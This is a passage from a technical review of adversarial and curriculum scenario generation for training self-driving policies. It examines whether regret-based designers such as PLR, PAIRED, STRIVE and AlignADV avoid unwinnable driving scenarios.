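CL4AD shows that a policy can learn faster, but not that it ends up driving better. Uniform sampling had already produced very high success rates. In 2025, Cornelisse and colleagues used it to train a policy on 10,000 scenes, and 99.8% of cars reached their goals in 10,000 new scenes with full nine-second recordings. They report a success rate of 99.4% when cars that start beside their goals are excluded.

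About 9% of those new scenes still contained at least one failure. Many of the worst scenes were roundabouts, busy intersections and fast roads. Prioritizing scenes should help most with these rare failures, but the time to reach 99% success does not measure them.

Randomly chosen Waymo scenes are also fairly easy. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 random scenes with 1,000 that require a lot of interaction. When the other cars followed simple rules, a planner that only stayed in its lane and kept its distance scored 55 out of 100 in the random scenes and 15 in the interactive ones.

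They also found that policies trained by self-play adapt too closely to their own driving style. In the interactive scenes, such a policy scored 60 when the other cars used the same policy and 39 when they followed their recordings. Some of that drop occurs because recorded cars cannot react and may drive into the policy's car. CL4AD's main test cannot reveal this weakness in a policy because the policy controls every car.

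Having enough different scenes matters at least as much as choosing among them. In their 2026 experiments, Cornelisse and colleagues tested ordinary self-play policies in 200 difficult scenes with recorded traffic. The at-fault collision rate was 46% after training on 10 scenes, 8% after 1,000, 4% after 10,000 and 5% after 50,000. Adding random scenes beyond 10,000 didn't help, but a designer that finds informative ones might.

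One proposal is to choose scenes by their average advantage, to give the policy more practice with sudden cut-ins and stationary obstacles. CL4AD's results favour MaxMC or learnability for fast learning. But for rare dangerous situations, a score that rises with unexpected crashes might be useful, if the crashes are avoidable.

CL4AD can only replay recorded scenes. Koprulu and colleagues plan to add ACCEL, which would need a way to move, add or remove cars while keeping the scene drivable. A learned designer such as PAIRED's would need to output every car's position and goal.

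They did not test robust PLR's rule of learning only from replayed scenes. The rule would make little difference with 1,000 scenes, because two rounds of new draws use nearly all of them and everything after that is replay. With 80,000 scenes, new ones would last for about the first 400 million of the two billion steps, so the rule could matter more.

CL4AD also lacks a minimax baseline. Recorded traffic would be an easy test for one, because a human driver reached every goal, so few scenes should be impossible to complete from their starting state.

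## Whether regret keeps out unwinnable driving scenarios in practice

Few recorded scenes are unwinnable, and most of the scenarios that researchers have used to test regret-based designers for driving are winnable too. None of the driving studies described so far counted how many unwinnable scenarios its designer selected. The closest evidence comes from mazes, and from two groups that generate attacks on a driving system and then check whether a better driver could have avoided the crash.

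### What a fair test needs

To test whether a designer avoids unwinnable scenarios, the scenario space must contain them at a known rate. Suppose 10% of randomly drawn merges have no usable gap. If such merges make up 2% of a designer's training scenarios, the designer is filtering them out. At 10% it does no better than chance, and at 40% it is oversampling them. If every merge were winnable, every designer would score zero, and the test couldn't distinguish between them.

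Someone also has to label each scenario as winnable or unwinnable, using a separate program called a solver. The policy in training can't do this, because it may fail a winnable scenario thousands of times. Exact labels are easy to get in a maze, because a search that spreads outwards from the start either reaches the goal or runs out of cells. Traffic is harder, because a solver's crash doesn't prove that a scenario is impossible. Physical limits do prove it in some cases, such as the car that needs 48 metres to stop and has 30. Others will stay undecided, and a careful count would list them separately.

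A designer can keep the count of impossible scenarios low by choosing only easy scenarios, so a low count is not enough. In this invented example, each designer supplies 100 training scenarios.

| | Already mastered | Winnable, not yet mastered | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer A | 95 | 4 | 1 |
| Designer B | 25 | 60 | 15 |

Designer A has far fewer impossible scenarios but gives the policy much less to learn. This could easily happen in practice, since Rutherford and colleagues found that PLR and ACCEL filled their buffers mostly with scenarios the policy had already mastered.

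The count of unwinnable scenarios should cover those the policy trains on, because robust PLR discards many of the scenarios it draws. The comparison should also include a minimax designer with the same generator and buffer. Otherwise, a difference in results may come from the generator or buffer rather than the objective, as it probably did on the race tracks.

### How the driving studies measure up

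| Study | Impossible scenarios in the space | Check on solvability | Minimax designer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, race tracks | Almost none | None | Yes |
| Brunnbauer and colleagues, intersection template | Probably some | None | No |
| Abouelazm and colleagues, road graph | Probably some | None | No |
| Koprulu and colleagues, recorded traffic | Very few | People drove every scene | No |

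The study with a minimax designer used tracks that a car can nearly always complete. The two studies in which other cars could make a crossing impossible had no minimax designer.

In all of these setups, part of the protection against unwinnable scenarios comes from how engineers described the scenarios. The track generator closes the loop and limits the curvature. The road graph puts vehicles only on lanes and gives them destinations they can reach by road. A recording shows that somebody got through the scenario. These constraints apply before the designer makes any choice, so they would help a minimax designer as much as a regret-based one.

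A recorded drive is strong evidence that a goal can be reached in simulation, but not a guarantee. In self-play, the other cars no longer follow their recorded paths, and the simulated car may not steer as finely as a person. These differences seem to make few goals unreachable, though. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy, trained on uniformly sampled scenes, got 99.8% of cars to their goals, so at most about 0.2% of those goals were unreachable, and a regret-based designer would have had almost nothing to filter out.

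The intersection studies could easily have reported the share of training scenarios that no version of the policy ever completed, which would have been an upper limit on the share of impossible ones. The highest return so far, which Brunnbauer and colleagues use in their MaxMC score, can't replace this figure because it may come from a drive that ended in a crash.

### Mazes with a sealed goal

Jiang and colleagues (2021) ran a maze experiment that was closer to a fair test. The designer places up to 25 blocks one at a time, then the starting position and the goal, and it can wall the goal in. The policy earns a reward only at the goal, so its return is always zero when the goal is walled in. The experiment included a minimax designer and regret-based ones. The table repeats the average scores given earlier and adds the mean returns in three of the eight test mazes.

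| Training method | All eight mazes | Sixteen Rooms | Sixteen Rooms 2 | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax designer | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Both regret-based methods beat the minimax designer, as the theory predicts. But these scores measure driving through new mazes, not how many training mazes were impossible. Domain randomization does nothing to avoid sealed goals, yet it scored twice as high as PAIRED overall and 0.7 to PAIRED's 0.0 in the second version of Sixteen Rooms. Something other than the share of impossible mazes must explain at least that part of the ranking.

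We would expect the minimax designer's result of 0.0 if it sealed off goals. But a designer that put reachable goals at the end of very long corridors might produce the same result, because a beginner would never get to them.

The two methods also generate mazes differently. Robust PLR selects from random mazes, and 25 randomly placed blocks probably seldom seal off the goal. The minimax designer is a neural network that can learn to place blocks where they do the most harm. A method that draws mazes at random would therefore train on fewer impossible ones than the minimax method, even without a regret score.

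Jiang and colleagues also tried a budget of 50 blocks. Placing more blocks at random makes the goal more likely to be walled off, but after about 500 million steps, policies trained with domain randomization or any of the replay methods solved almost every test maze. PAIRED did worse than domain randomization with this budget. The larger budget made random mazes more complex and more useful for training, and any impossible mazes among them did little lasting harm. A modest share of unwinnable scenarios may therefore be tolerable if the rest are good for training.

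To track the difficulty of the training mazes, the researchers logged the shortest path to the goal and gave unsolvable mazes a length of 0. Averaging these lengths mixes difficulty with solvability. If a fifth of the mazes are unsolvable and the rest have paths of 20 steps, the average is 16, the same as if every maze were solvable in 16 steps. Comparing the fraction of zeros would show which designers produce fewer unsolvable mazes.

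PAIRED's incentive to avoid sealed mazes is also weaker than it may seem. The designer gets no reward for such a maze, but no penalty either. If the two drivers have become equally good, or equally bad, at everything else the designer proposes, it gets no reward for those mazes either, and so has no particular reason to keep the goal reachable.

### Searching for a way out of the crash

Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, tested solvability directly. Their method, STRIVE, alters a recorded traffic scene until another vehicle hits the car under test, then searches for a path that would have avoided the collision:

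1. The method starts from eight seconds of real traffic. The first two seconds stay fixed and the other six can change.
2. A neural network trained on recorded traffic represents each vehicle's future path by a short list of numbers. Changing the numbers changes the path, and the network also estimates how likely people are to drive that way.
3. An optimizer adjusts the numbers for all the other vehicles until one of them hits the car. It penalizes unlikely driving, but less so for the attacking vehicle, because the recordings contain no collisions to learn from.
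4. A second optimization keeps the other vehicles on their new paths and adjusts the car's path to avoid the collision. If it fails, the researchers discard the scene.

Nobody has to choose the attacker in advance. The optimizer gives vehicle i at time t the weight

δ = e^(−d) / Σ e^(−d)

where d is its distance from the car and the sum covers all vehicles and times. If one vehicle comes within 2 metres and another within 5, and nothing else is near, their weights are about 0.95 and 0.05. Nearly all the effort then goes into steering the closer vehicle into the car.

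Rempe and colleagues attacked two targets, one that only replayed the recorded car's path and a rule-based planner that reacted to traffic but couldn't change lanes.

| Target | Attacked scenes that ended in a collision | Collisions with an escape path |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed path | 43.7% | 82.4% |
| Rule-based planner | 27.4% | 86.8% |

The search therefore found no way to avoid 17.6% of the collisions with the replayed car and 13.2% of those with the planner. Its failure rate was highest for collisions from behind. Some of the crashes it failed to avoid may have been avoidable, since the search favours plausible driving and could miss a violent swerve.

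The researchers also built a simpler attacker, which controls one vehicle chosen in advance and doesn't use the learned traffic model. In scenes where both methods caused a collision with the replayed car, the search found an escape from 73.4% of the simpler attacker's collisions and 83.5% of STRIVE's. Up to 26.6% of the simpler attacker's collisions may therefore have been unavoidable. This is close to a measurement of how often a minimax designer creates unwinnable traffic scenes, and it supports the usual worry about such designers. The comparison also shows that a realistic model of other drivers can remove many impossible scenes before anyone estimates regret or runs a solver.

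Tuning the rule-based planner on attacked and ordinary scenes together cut its collision rate in attacked scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it in ordinary traffic from 4.6% to 6.0%. A version that switched to separate settings when it detected danger collided in 54.3% of attacked scenes and stayed at 4.6% in ordinary ones. The comparison didn't include a planner tuned on unfiltered attacks, so it doesn't show how much the solvability check contributed.

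Many head-on and rear collisions remained under every setting the researchers tried, because the planner could not leave its lane. A scene can therefore be unwinnable for a particular driver even when an escape path is known. Even when the researchers picked the best settings for each unaltered recording, the planner collided in 3.2% of them, although the original drivers had not. A solver's labels are valid for a policy only if both can perform the same manoeuvres.

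Generating one attack on the planner takes six to seven minutes when the scene has ten vehicles. At that speed, filling a buffer of 1,000 scenarios would take more than 100 hours without parallel computing. That may be acceptable for tuning a planner, but it is slow for reinforcement learning, where the designer has to keep up with a changing policy.

### Teaching the attacker to leave a way out

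Mei and colleagues run their solver, the rule-based expert driver mentioned earlier, before training starts. Their method, AlignADV, uses 480 scenes from the Waymo dataset:

1. A network that predicts traffic proposes 32 future paths for a vehicle near the learning car.
2. The expert drives the learning car in each of the 32 resulting scenes. The scene counts as solvable if the expert has no collision and completes at least 85% of the route.
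3. The researchers pair a solvable path with an unsolvable one from the same scene and fine-tune the network to prefer the solvable one.
4. The driving policy trains against the fine-tuned network without further checks by the expert.

If all 32 paths are solvable, the scene provides no pairs. If none are solvable, the researchers prefer paths where the expert gets at least 2 percentage points further along the route.

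The fine-tuning uses direct preference optimization, a technique developed for language models. For each pair, it minimizes

−log σ(β[log(G(w)/G₀(w)) − log(G(l)/G₀(l))])

Here w is the solvable path and l the unsolvable one, G₀ and G are the network's probabilities before and after fine-tuning, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.05. The loss starts at about 0.693. If fine-tuning doubles the probability of the solvable path and halves that of the unsolvable one, the loss falls to 0.659. Fine-tuning therefore shifts the network's probability towards attacks that the expert survived.

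Unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, which raised the solvability rate from 96.05% to 99.87%. The attacks stayed about as dangerous, with the average minimum time to collision unchanged at 0.58 seconds. They also stayed varied, as the average distance between alternative paths fell only from 2.77 to 2.71 metres.

The same expert supplied the labels for fine-tuning and the final count behind these solvability rates, so 99.87% measures how well the network learned to meet that expert's standard. Another solver might give different rates, because this expert is not especially skilled. It brakes hard when it predicts a collision from the front or side, and speeds up to escape one from behind if the road ahead is clear. Its steering only follows the lane, so an attack that a driver could avoid only by swerving counts as unsolvable. An attack that ends in a safe stop too early in the route may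 count as unsolvable too.

The expert also knows exactly where every other vehicle will be, which no real driver does. If a car cuts in without warning and leaves half a second to react, the expert can start braking two seconds before the car moves. The scene would then count as solvable, even though a policy that sees only the present may be unable to solve it. STRIVE's search and true regret also rely on this knowledge of the future.

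The original rate of 96% may also understate the problem in training, because it covers all the proposed paths, while the method uses only the path most likely to cause a crash. That path is probably unsolvable more often than the average one.

To see how much solvability helped, Mei and colleagues trained policies for up to a million steps and tested them on 98 other scenes, with ordinary traffic and with attacks. The first three rows below use random sampling.

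| Training scenarios | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Crashes, under attack | Route completed, ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% |
| Unfiltered attacks | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% |

Making the attacks solvable cut the crash rate by 1.2 percentage points in ordinary traffic and 2.5 under attack. In a set of 98 scenes, 1.2 points is about one scene, and the standard deviations of the two crash rates in ordinary traffic were 1.3 and 2.6 points. The benefit is plausible but small. Learning speed improved more clearly, at least in ordinary traffic, where the policy got its crash rate below 16% after about 693,000 steps instead of 950,000. Under attack, it needed only 6% fewer steps to reach the corresponding target of 36%.

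In this experiment, the policy trained with unfiltered attacks, some of them unsolvable, completed more of its route than the policy trained on recordings alone. Mei and colleagues warn that unsolvable scenes can make a policy over-cautious, but an over-cautious policy should have completed less.

### Choosing attacks by predicted failure

The largest improvement in ordinary traffic came from how Mei and colleagues sampled the scenes. They give each scene the weight 1 − p, where p is the policy's predicted chance of success. Rutherford and colleagues tried the same weight, but it worked well only when they restricted it to solvable scenarios. AlignADV resembles their restricted version but uses a fine-tuned generator instead of a strict filter.

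A neural network predicts p, so the policy doesn't have to drive every scene again. One input is a list of the policy's actions in 149 standard situations, which the researchers call a behavioural fingerprint. The network also receives the actions the current policy would take in states from an earlier drive through the scene, with estimates of how good those actions are. It predicts the outcome correctly 73% of the time. Among the tenth of cases it rates most likely to fail, 88.5% do fail.

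PLR's scores were probably outdated with 80,000 recorded scenes, and the predictions, updated every 25,000 steps, are one way to avoid that problem. Ranking the solvable attacks by the policy's past results gave a crash rate of 14.9% in ordinary traffic, and a fixed ranking by complexity and risk gave 14.7%. Neither improved on random sampling, but using the predictions lowered the rate to 11.8%.

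All three ways of choosing scenes used solvable attacks. No policy trained on unfiltered attacks chosen by predicted failure, so the experiment can't show whether this sampling would have filled training with unwinnable scenes. Training one and counting the scenes the expert could not survive would have been a good test of a minimax designer in traffic. Adding PLR to the same experiment would have tested regret.

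### Impassable ground

Off-road driving should be a better test than a race track, because natural terrain can block a vehicle's way. *Adversarial Scene Generation for Virtual Validation* (2022) used reinforcement learning to find scenes that cause an off-road vehicle as much trouble as possible. A solid line of boulders would meet that goal without exposing any fault in the software.

On the University of Michigan's *Automotive Research Projects* page, the Michigan group describes a narrower aim of looking for scenes where a person could easily find a good path but the vehicle stops abruptly or hits an obstacle. In 2024 the group turned to a search guided by regret, which suits this aim. If a reference driver stands in for the person, regret is zero when a line of boulders stops both it and the vehicle, and high when only the vehicle misses an open route.

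A fixed reference driver would avoid one of PAIRED's problems, because it wouldn't have to learn the terrain at the same time as the vehicle. But its own weaknesses would still affect the search. If it couldn't find a narrow passage between the boulders, the passage would look impassable and the search would move elsewhere.

The group also wants to alter scenes that the vehicle already handles until it can no longer handle them. Because the original scene is passable, a route through it is known to exist, unless a change blocks it. This kind of search finds faults in an existing driving system, so even if it clearly outperformed adversarial search, that would not show whether training on the resulting scenes produces a better policy.

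### Using a solver to estimate regret

Regret scores can be computed without a solver, and they change as the policy changes, whereas a solver would still label a merge as winnable after the policy had mastered it. But a solver can identify a winnable scenario before the policy has ever won it, which the usual PLR scores could not do in the earlier example of a hard merge and an impossible one.

Engineers could combine the two by letting the solver supply the missing return. If the solver has driven the same scenario, the MaxMC estimate becomes

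max(R_max, R_solver) − V(s₀)

In the hard merge, the policy has only earned −10 and predicts −10. A solver that gets through earns 10, so the estimated regret is 20, which matches the true regret. In the impossible merge, the solver also earns −10, so the estimate stays at 0. This is equivalent to PAIRED with an antagonist that is competent from the start. None of the driving studies above tested this approach, but it follows directly from the definition of regret.

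Using the solver in the formula is safer than using it as a filter. If the solver misses a way to avoid the crash, a filter discards a useful scenario, perhaps one the policy has already learned to win, while the formula's estimate falls back to ordinary MaxMC. The formula would also keep scenarios where a crash is unavoidable but the solver's crash is gentler than the policy's. Engineers who don't want those in training could add Mei and colleagues' threshold on the best return.

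Hindsight is a bigger problem for the combined score. If the solver escapes a cut-in only because it has advance information about it, the policy can never match that return. The estimated regret then stays large, and the designer may keep choosing the scene, as it did with the blind junctions. The solver should get only the observations the policy gets, or at least wait a realistic reaction time before responding.

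The solver could add little computation, because it is most useful in scenarios that the policy has failed every time. If those make up a seventh of a buffer of 1,000, as the earlier estimate for PLR suggests, about 140 need checking. When the other vehicles follow fixed paths or rules, one successful run proves that a scenario is winnable, and it doesn't need to be checked again. Scenarios that neither the solver nor any version of the policy has won may or may not be winnable. They could get a small, fixed share of training, much as So and colleagues reserve some for scenarios their policy has yet to win.
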